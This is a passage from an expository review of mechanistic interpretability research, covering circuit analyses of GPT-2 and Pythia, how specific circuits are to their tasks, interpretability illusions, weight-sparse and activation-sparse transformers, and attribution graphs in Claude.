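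By contrast, they estimated that one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model trained on broad text, has at least 5,600 effective features, more than ten times its number of neurons. The difference is in the expected direction, but they warn that the measure depends on the autoencoder's settings and is reliable only for comparing networks analysed in the same way. In a network trained on three parity tasks, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew if the penalty on activity was strong enough, but kept rising if the penalty was weak. They describe all these results as preliminary.

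None of these experiments compares how features split in two versions of the same architecture, one trained on narrow data and the other on broad data, using the same dictionary settings. That would be the most direct test of whether breadth is responsible.

### Computation without discrete features

Some researchers doubt that networks compute with discrete features. Bhalla and colleagues think that curved shapes are probably the natural units of computation and that single directions are often only fragments of them. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues studied recurrent networks trained only to repeat a sequence. These networks stored the token at each position using activations of a particular size, without a separate direction for each position. If discrete features can fail to describe even a network trained on one simple task, broad training can't be the only reason for such failures.

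The usual reply is that researchers may have chosen the wrong features. Bricken and colleagues point to Othello-GPT, whose record of the board proved linear once researchers looked for "mine" and "theirs". Elhage and colleagues accept that networks can store information in non-linear ways, but expect this to be inefficient. They also note that one can redescribe even their own example as a linear representation with more exotic features. Curved families of features need an even smaller change to the theory, because an activation can still be a sum of a few parts if each part can be a point on a curve as well as a position along a line.

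The reply is sometimes right. In the Othello case, the new description was simpler and let researchers edit the board. But if researchers can always propose more exotic features, no result could count against the theory. They should accept a new set of features only if it predicts what happens when someone changes the activations, as the path from Wednesday to Thursday did in Llama.

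## Task circuits in pretrained language models

A broadly trained language model has far more features than anyone can describe at once, so most circuit studies of such models use prompts that share one pattern. The resulting circuits can look as neat as those in networks trained on a single task, but some of that neatness may come from the choice of prompts.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time. A simple rule that gives the same answer is to list the names, cross out any that appear twice, and output the one that is left.

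The researchers traced the circuit backwards from the output. They replaced one attention head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along chosen routes through the model. This variant of activation patching, called path patching, shows which heads affect the answer directly. They then looked for the heads that influence those heads, and so on. In the example, the circuit works as follows:

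1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads, which normally help a model continue a repeated sequence, supply the same information by another route.
2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and bring this information to the end of the sentence.
3. Name mover heads at the same position attend to earlier names and copy them to the output. The signal from the S-inhibition heads steers them away from "John", so they mostly copy "Mary".

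The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, and the position has the larger effect. To check that name mover heads copy names, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Two other kinds of head complicate this account. Negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to reduce the penalty for confident mistakes. Backup name mover heads take over when the usual ones fail. When the researchers disabled all three name mover heads, the average difference between the two names' scores fell by only 5%. They suspect that GPT-2 developed these backups because it was trained with dropout, which rewards a network for working when parts are missing.

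The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues instead report that it contains 1.1% of all combinations of a head and a position in the sentence. The circuit leaves out the MLP blocks, which kept running in every main experiment. Removing any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task.

#### How complete the circuit is

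The circuit kept 87% of the score difference when the researchers set all the other heads to their average activations. They also tried a harder test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the two should still behave alike. They did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or all the heads of one kind. But when the researchers searched for the worst cases, they found sets whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, compared with an original score difference of 3.56.

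A smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads missed the full model's score by 0.1 instead of 0.46. But it did worse when the researchers removed more heads, so a high faithfulness score doesn't show that a circuit is complete.

The explanation led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. The researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was only 0.4%. This partly meets Sharkey and colleagues' standard for understanding a mechanism. But on the sentences the model got wrong, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the circuit description doesn't cover.

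### Stricter tests

A circuit can match the full model on which name is more likely and still differ from it on the rest of the prediction. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) compared the probabilities that the model and the circuit assign to every possible next token. They ran the circuit on 1,000 sentences from the task, taking the activations outside the circuit from each of 1,000 altered sentences, which gave a million combinations. The KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64 in the worst case.

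Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. The test used ordinary sentences from the original task, with only eight possible objects, so other objects might expose more failures. But it was also harsher than Wang and colleagues' test, because the altered sentence could mention a different place and object as well as different names.

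Another well-known GPT-2 circuit matched the full model more closely. It completes date ranges such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. Its divergence from the model averaged 2.09 and never exceeded 5.31. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit and the model agreed on the most likely answer.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a good circuit into three statistical tests:

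- The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to do better on a random example.
- Once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
- Removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one from a randomly added path.

Two circuits that researchers had written as programs and compiled into transformers passed all three tests, as they should. The indirect-object and date circuits failed all three. About 20% of the connections in the first and 50% of those in the second could be removed without making the circuit less faithful. Two circuits from toy transformers did better. The one that continues repeated sequences passed the second and third tests, and the one that completes descriptions of Python functions passed the third. This fits the view that small networks have tidier circuits, but four circuits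 for four different tasks are too few to establish it.

The indirect-object circuit is still far from arbitrary, since it reproduced the model's performance better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections did. These tests are stronger evidence against the claims that the circuit is complete and minimal than against the claim that it captures something the model does.

### The same algorithm in different heads

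If the circuit were an accident of one model, it should not recur in others. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the circuit in the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens and have many saved checkpoints. They extracted circuits for four simple tasks from models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

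Name mover heads appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes, while the models were learning the indirect-object task or just before. Individual heads did not always keep the same function. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began moving names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads compensated, and the model's performance didn't fall.

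Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed too by measuring how much each of its three steps relied on the expected kinds of head. For example, they compared the effect of disabling the S-inhibition heads' input to the name mover heads with the effect of disabling all input to the name mover heads. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect at each step and more than 70% at the last, and these shares stayed stable as training continued.

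The circuits did not match exactly across models. The 160-million-parameter model lacked duplicate token heads, and heads that suppress repeated names helped the model in Pythia but work against the right answer in GPT-2. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more parts. The researchers studied only one model family and only tasks that small models can learn, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

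Nanda and colleagues' addition networks also used the same algorithm but with different frequencies. So with both narrow and broad training, a description of the algorithm's steps may apply to other networks even when a list of parts doesn't.

### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani tested how much the circuits for unrelated tasks differ, which the GPT-2 and Pythia studies did not cover. Their tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

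They needed a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, so patching every part separately would have taken too long. One of their two methods, EAP-IG, estimates the effect of patching a part c as

(a_c(x′) − a_c(x)) · (average gradient)

where a_c is the part's activation, x is the original prompt and x′ is an altered prompt with a different answer. The gradient measures how much a small change in the activation affects the score of the right answer, and the method averages it over five points between the two prompts. The other method, RelP, also multiplies a difference in activations by a gradient, but takes the gradient from a simplified copy of the model that treats some nonlinear steps as fixed.

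Each example's circuit consisted of the top 10% of parts by estimated effect. The task circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits. The table gives reuse (the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit) and the specificity gap.

| Parts counted | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
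| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks recur across examples but differ little between tasks, while circuits made of neurons vary from example to example but differ clearly between tasks. The pattern held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

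#### Why the larger parts look unspecific

The size of the circuits partly explains this. The smaller Gemma models have 234 attention heads and MLP blocks in total, so a circuit made of the top 10% contains 24 of them. Only 26 of the 234 are MLP blocks, but under EAP-IG they filled almost all 24 places. Circuits for any two tasks therefore had to be similar, and those for Boolean logic and indirect objects were identical. Removing nearly every MLP block would probably damage performance on any task.

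This can't be the whole explanation, because heads made up more than half of every such circuit in the Llama and Qwen models, where the gap was still between −0.6 and 2.7 points. In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were heads. One of these heads attended to digits in addition problems, truth values in Boolean logic and names in the indirect-object task, so it seems to have a general role in picking out relevant words.

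Addition was a partial exception. Li and Subramani compared its circuit with another task's, counting only parts that appeared in every example. When they removed only the parts of the addition circuit that the other circuit lacked, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Removing the corresponding parts for the other five tasks did at least as much damage elsewhere.

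The choice of method also mattered. When the parts were heads and MLP blocks, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had only 23% of their combined parts in common, while two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had 56% in common. A researcher comparing circuits from different studies could easily mistake a difference between methods for a difference between tasks or models.

#### Why the smaller parts do not recur

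Some of the low reuse among neurons reflects differences between the examples. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features. For the indirect-object task, they removed the 256 features that appeared in at least half of the examples, and the model still answered every question correctly. When they instead removed the top 10% of features for each sentence, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of at least 160,000. They concluded that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from sentence to sentence.

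This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' circuit. A name mover head can copy any name, so it counts as the same part whether the answer is Mary or John, but the features it reads and writes may differ for each name. The same mechanism can therefore show high reuse when measured by heads and low reuse when measured by features.

Autoencoder features did not combine the advantages of the larger and smaller parts. Their mean reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model, and their specificity was about the same. The feature circuits were roughly ten times smaller than the neuron circuits. Quadrupling the dictionary size hardly changed reuse on the three tasks tested, so feature splitting is unlikely to be the main reason reuse was low.

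#### Reuse during training

Li and Subramani also followed circuits of heads and MLP blocks through the training of OLMo-2-1B, a model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. They used a stricter rule, requiring a part to appear in at least 95% of examples, so the figures aren't comparable with those in the table. Reuse was highest during the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. For most of the rest of training, it was 7% to 19% on addition and 19% to 26% on the indirect-object task.

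The indirect-object task gives better evidence than addition or the multiple-choice tasks that the circuits started tidy and became tangled as the model learned more. A larger version of the indirect-object circuit was already necessary after 9 billion tokens. On the other tasks, the model performed near chance for most of training, so the early circuits couldn't have been mechanisms for solving them. Without a model of the same design trained on narrower data, we can't tell whether the decline comes from the breadth of the text or from longer training.

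### Small circuits of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reached a more favourable conclusion about neurons. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". For each of four sentence patterns, they ranked neurons with RelP on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the result on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated that preference.

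Earlier studies had found circuits of neurons to be much less compact than circuits of autoencoder features, partly because of where they measured. A neuron produces one number, which the MLP's output weights spread over many dimensions of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues measured that number directly and found circuits about 100 times smaller than those found by measuring the MLP's output dimensions. Switching from a gradient method like EAP-IG to RelP closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder features. The neuron circuits were also compact when they ranked neurons without using the paired sentences, although the sentences still followed the same templates.

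They then examined a two-step question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. An automatic search found 257 important neurons in the version of the model trained to follow instructions. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. The "state" group had no such effect on the top answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

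#### Why both findings can be true

Arora and colleagues found that a few hundred neurons can carry a behaviour, while Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits hardly recur. The two studies selected neurons differently. Arora and colleagues averaged each neuron's importance over a dataset and kept the highest scores, whereas Li and Subramani kept neurons that appeared in at least half of the examples. A neuron that matters a great deal in 40% of sentences and not at all in the rest could easily rank in the top 200 by average importance, but Li and Subramani would exclude it from the task circuit.

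Li and Subramani's circuits were also much larger. The top 10% of neurons for one example is between 23,000 and 35,000 neurons, most of which probably matter little. Even a reuse of 3.9% is roughly a thousand neurons. On average, removing the recurring neurons reduced accuracy by about 49% of its original value, beyond the reduction from removing the same number of random neurons. So a fairly small core can be important even though it makes up little of each example's circuit. Size doesn't fully explain the low reuse, though, because neurons still recurred much less than heads and MLP blocks when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1%.

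The prompts probably matter as well. Subject-verb agreement depends on whether one noun is singular or plural, and all the prompts in a given dataset had the same grammatical structure. Each science question draws on different facts, and the neuron circuits for these questions had some of the lowest reuse. To settle the matter, researchers could run Arora and colleagues' method on all six tasks and check whether the 200 neurons that suffice on average also suffice for each example.

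### Interpretability illusions

Researchers who look at a narrow set of inputs can also misread what a part does. They often interpret a neuron by looking for a common theme in the inputs that activate it most. A neuron that responds to legal citations and chess notation would look like a citation neuron to someone who searched only court judgments. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron in BERT, an early language model, could appear to have a single meaning in one dataset but not in another. They called this kind of mistake an interpretability illusion.

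A simplified version of a whole mechanism can mislead in the same way. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to match brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the second attention layer by keeping only the few most important dimensions of the vectors that determine where it attends. Four dimensions were enough to reproduce nearly all of the network's predictions on familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original network was still almost always right, but the simplified one often disagreed with it.

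Another simplification, which erred in the opposite direction, made each position attend only to its highest-scoring bracket. This is close to what the network appeared to do, and it worked on unfamiliar structures of normal depth. On deeper nesting, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified network did slightly better, so someone who relied on the simplification would have overestimated the original. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages.

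These networks had all been trained narrowly, so narrow training doesn't prevent such illusions. Nanda and colleagues avoided them in their account of modular addition because they could test it on every possible input.

### How much comes from the prompts

A fixed template removes much of what a model normally has to compute. Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of heads outside the circuit with averages from sentences that used the same template. Those averages still contain the sentence's grammar and the information that a name should come next. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between two names, not how it predicts that a name comes next. With more varied prompts, a circuit would also have to include the components that make this prediction, and would probably be larger.

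Researchers also leave parts of the model intact without counting them as part of the circuit. The indirect-object circuit contains only attention heads and relies on intact MLP blocks, while Arora and colleagues' verb circuits contain only MLP neurons and rely on intact attention. These circuits would be bigger if they had to include everything the behaviour needs. Leaving parts out therefore makes a circuit look small, much as the choice of prompts does.

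Narrow prompts can also fail to reveal what else a component does, as Olah found with the components he had linked to arithmetic. Tigges and colleagues note that nobody had yet described what name mover heads do across all the text a model sees. Li and Subramani's results suggest that this is a general problem for heads and MLP blocks, since most circuits no longer looked separate once compared with circuits for other tasks. Training a model to have sparse weights is an attempt to make the circuits themselves smaller, whereas narrowing the prompts leaves the model unchanged.

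Narrow prompts don't explain why the same three steps appear in models of different sizes, why random circuits do worse, or how the GPT-2 circuit led to a correct prediction about sentences outside the original templates. The evidence suggests that narrow prompts are a large part of why a circuit is small and appears separate, but a smaller part of why its main steps are readable. None of these studies measured the effect of narrow prompts directly. Researchers could do so by starting with one template, adding more varied prompts in stages, and recording how many parts the circuit needs at each stage to remain equally faithful.

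## Language models trained to have sparse weights

If dense connections are part of the reason circuits overlap, a model could have tidier circuits without being trained on a narrower task. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to every dimension of the residual stream. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI models in which almost all the weights are zero. Each neuron has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons or dimensions.

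### Training and pruning

The training data were about 35 billion tokens of Python code generated by GPT-4 models, including 10 billion tokens of especially simple and repetitive code. These data are much broader than a single task but much narrower than web text.

After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually reduced the share of weights they kept, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. This method removes individual connections, whereas the group-lasso penalty in the parity experiments removed whole neurons.

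To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model has to continue a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set and with "+=" if it is a string. For each task, they trained an on-off switch for every node. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream. Switched-off nodes stayed at their average activation over the training data. The researchers tried to keep as few nodes as possible while reaching a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. A circuit's size is the number of edges, or nonzero weights, between the remaining nodes.

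### Closing a string

In Python, a string that opens with a single quote must close with one, and the same goes for double quotes. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

1. At the opening quote, two neurons in the first MLP become active. One detects a quote of either kind. The other identifies the kind, with a positive value for a double quote and a negative value for a single one.
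2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal from there. A positive value raises the score of the double quote, and a negative value raises that of the single quote.

The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to this circuit. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task. They also checked what its nodes do across the full range of training data. One node was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They picked that node as a good example, and some of the others had additional meanings.

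### Counting brackets

Another task is to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether it sits inside another list. The model detects each opening bracket, and an attention head then averages this signal over all the tokens so far, giving each the same weight. This average estimates the nesting depth. A second head compares it with a threshold and makes the model output two closing brackets if it is high enough.

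An average is a poor way to count because it depends on the length of the text. If 2 of 20 tokens are opening brackets, the average is 0.1. If 2 of 80 are, it falls to 0.025, which is lower than the 0.05 produced by a single bracket among 20 tokens. The explanation therefore predicts that the model will mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The model made this mistake even without pruning. The researchers also put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, and the model closed the list with two brackets, again as predicted.

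These successes come close to Sharkey and colleagues' standard for understanding a mechanism. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Those models may estimate depth in a similar way, though the shared weakness doesn't prove they have the same circuit.

The published diagram of this circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, partly because Gao and colleagues simplified it by hand. They removed parts that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate. The six channels they describe have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the attention channels and neurons they left out have another 1,217. They think this circuit would be hard to trace without data from the task.

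The only other circuit they examined in this detail tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. The researchers chose all three tasks because their circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

### Sparse and dense models with the same loss

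Gao and colleagues also pruned a dense model that predicted Python code about as well as a sparse one. On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Both models learned from the same kind of data, so the breadth of training can't explain the difference. Deleting only the sparse model's circuit for a task severely damaged performance on that task, so these small circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

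The exact ratio depends on whether one counts edges or neurons. In a dense model, every neuron that survives pruning connects to every surviving dimension of the residual stream, so the number of edges grows quickly. Counting only neurons might show a smaller gap between sparse and dense models, as the compact neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues suggest.

A model trained on a task as narrow as modular addition can still be hard to read if its attention is dense. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained two small transformers only on two-digit addition. Both predicted the sums in the examples correctly. The ordinary one spread information about each digit over all the positions in the text, which made its method extremely hard to follow. The other was trained with a penalty on the number of connections between positions.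 Its first layer attended to the digits it had to add, and its second attended to the carry only when there was one.

#### The cost of sparsity

Making weights sparser in a model of fixed size produces smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while holding the number of nonzero weights constant makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Training on more tokens improved predictions but generally made the circuits bigger. This suggests that longer training alone can make circuits less tidy, a possibility that Li and Subramani's measurements on OLMo-2-1B left open.

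Gao and colleagues could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this was still a challenge in November 2026. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Better software could reduce this, but modern chips are designed to multiply full blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros waste most of that capacity. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

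### Does pruning find the real circuit?

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two tasks that involved choosing a pronoun. On a third task, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable, but several tests suggested that the full models were not using them.

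The first test was a nonsensical task. After a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods", the pruned model had to predict "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The model would not have learned this rule from any story, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The corresponding task of predicting "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes. Choosing which nodes to keep is a form of training, and it can evidently create behaviour the model never learned.

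Pruning also changed what some parts did. In one circuit, a node was active on male names in the full model but on female names after pruning. In another, a node distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. An attention head that focused on the name in the full model attended equally to every token in the pruned one. This still worked because the remaining nodes were nearly inactive on all other words.

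One test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model got 81% of sentences right when both people had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the second method. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used only the second method and were almost always wrong when the genders matched.

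#### Why small circuits can mislead

Part of the problem may be that transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it. Pruning removes most of what the layers write to the stream, so the rescaling magnifies what is left. A few nodes can then have an effect that required many in the full model. When Drori fixed the scale at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. They also generalised more like the full model in one case, but less like it in a smaller model.

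Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. The results also don't show that OpenAI's circuits are wrong. Drori replaced pruned activations with zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori suspects that averages would have been more faithful, but with averages even the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which the researcher replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with values that node takes on other text.

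The bracket explanation is better supported than the average circuit size because its predictions held in the unpruned model. The comparison with dense models relies on pruning throughout, and Drori proposes repeating it with a more faithful method. A reader of the post suggested a method in which an adversary chooses which discarded nodes to remove, so that a circuit can't succeed merely because the errors from removing them cancel out.

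Circuits in dense models have a similar weakness. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested four circuits for the indirect-object task, including one that researchers had found by hand. The circuits matched the full model's answer at least 97% of the time when that answer was right, but only 11% to 42% of the time when it was wrong. A circuit for completing descriptions of Python functions reproduced 69% of the model's errors, so the problem isn't universal. Circuits selected for getting a task right may leave out the parts of the model that cause its errors.

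### Interpreting one weight at a time

One way to avoid these problems is to study weights without choosing a task or pruning the model. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a person could understand a single weight across the model's whole training distribution. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a large sample of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs intended to describe those places, such as "the current token is a number".

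To test a description, the researchers removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the description applied. Restoring it there had to undo at least 75% of the damage, while restoring it only where the description didn't apply had to undo no more than 25%. The description could cover at most half of the text, and it also had to work on text that the language model hadn't seen.

| Model | Training text | Weights that passed on one new sample | Weights that passed reliably on ten |
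|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | Simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | Simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | Varied text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. Drori's two models give the best evidence on how density affects interpretability because they were trained on the same stories. By the stricter measure, the share of interpretable weights was about six times as large in the sparse model. The two dense models differ in both size and the breadth of their training text, and their scores are too close to zero to show whether breadth matters.

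Some individual weights are more specific than the neurons they feed. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Different weights matter for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Another weight, in the string-closing circuit, helps stop the model from closing a string too early. No description based on the current token alone worked for this weight, but one that also used tokens up to eight positions back did.

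Even in the sparsest model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the stricter test. Some of these weights may have a clear function that the short programs can't express, since most of the programs use only one token or its neighbours. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same. A successful description also specifies only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

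### Sparse activations

Researchers can also make a model's activations sparse. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a model on short children's stories, leaving its weights dense but allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. A language model described each of 100 neurons, then used the descriptions to predict whether each neuron would be active on new examples. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 60% for a dense model with the same loss and 67% for a dense model with equally many neurons. Having more neurons therefore explains only a small part of the improvement.

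The researchers also trained a smaller, dense MLP to imitate one of the sparse ones. Each of its neurons combined about 150 of the sparse MLP's neurons, which means that nearly the same computation can look tidy or tangled depending on how many neurons carry it out. The large number of neurons and the simple text may help explain why sparse activations worked better here than in Bricken and colleagues' experiments. The circuits were also small, with a median of 12 neurons, but each explained the model's prediction for only one prompt.

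### From sparse models to existing ones

Since sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried to use them to explain an existing dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside it, together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP block. The training rewarded the sparse model for matching the dense model's predictions, even when the computation started in one model and finished in the other.

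In one experiment, the researchers found the part of the sparse model that records which kind of quote opened a string. They changed its value from double to single and used a bridge to make the equivalent change in the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the dense model represents the same features, but they don't show that it connects them in the same way. Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary and suggest training bridged models only on important kinds of input, such as those involving deception. This would save computation but bring back the risks of narrow analysis.

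Deleting weights from a finished model may not make its circuits tidier. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning made the weights of an image-recognition transformer more modular, but not its computation.

Draye and colleagues instead continued training existing language models with a penalty on attention between tokens, adjusting the penalty to keep the loss close to its original value. After this training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its possible attention connections, and OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, used 0.44%. On several standard tasks, circuits in the retrained models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5 to 97 times fewer connections between parts. For example, the retrained GPT-2 needed 9 heads to copy a sequence of letters, while the original needed 61.

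This method works on much larger models than sparse training does, and those models had already learned from broad text. But it simplifies only attention and leaves the weights dense. Also, the smaller circuits are in the retrained models, and the original models may have done the same tasks differently.

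## Whether clean results carry over to frontier systems

Researchers have studied small, tidy networks for three main reasons: to prove that people can understand a trained network at all, to try out methods on mechanisms they can check, and, most ambitiously, in the hope of predicting what large models contain.

Nanda and colleagues explained one network trained on modular addition well enough to test their account on every possible input. That one success is enough to prove that a trained network can be explained this thoroughly, but it doesn't show that anyone could do the same for a model millions of times larger.

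Toy results have a mixed record at predicting how large models work. Toy models of superposition led researchers to expect that large models pack many features into few dimensions, and dictionaries based on that idea recovered features that change Claude's behaviour. The rotation algorithm was less predictive, since Llama arranges the months in a circle but adds them as ordinary decimal numbers. So far, small networks have been more useful for deciding what kinds of representation to look for than for predicting which algorithm a large model will use. Nanda and colleagues also hoped that tracking a hidden circuit could warn of abrupt new abilities in larger models, but their measurements used the frequencies of the finished circuit, so they could trace its growth only in hindsight.

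In the forum exchange about narrow analysis, Chris Olah argued that the case for studying a toy model depends on how much researchers can learn from it about real models. They can judge that only by studying large models directly.

### Attribution graphs

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model with separate paths for the size and the last digit of a sum. They built each graph in three steps:

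1. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It reads what goes into each MLP and predicts what comes out, using a few active features from a total of 30 million. A feature in one layer can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one.
2. For each prompt, they replaced the MLP neurons with these features and kept the attention patterns that Claude had produced. They added "error nodes" for whatever the features failed to reproduce.
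3. They calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output, removed the weak connections, and grouped similar features by hand.

In one prompt, the researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "say a capital" to produce "Austin". The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in Claude itself and activated features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so Claude seemed to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

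Another graph suggested that Claude sometimes plans a rhyme. After a line of verse ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the next line. Suppressing or replacing these features changed how the next line ended. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, Claude may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may have missed the planning.

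#### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement of a tool they built, on prompts they chose, not a measured success rate on ordinary use. Even in the successful cases, they say, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Many of the remaining features do routine work, such as marking that a prompt is about numbers.

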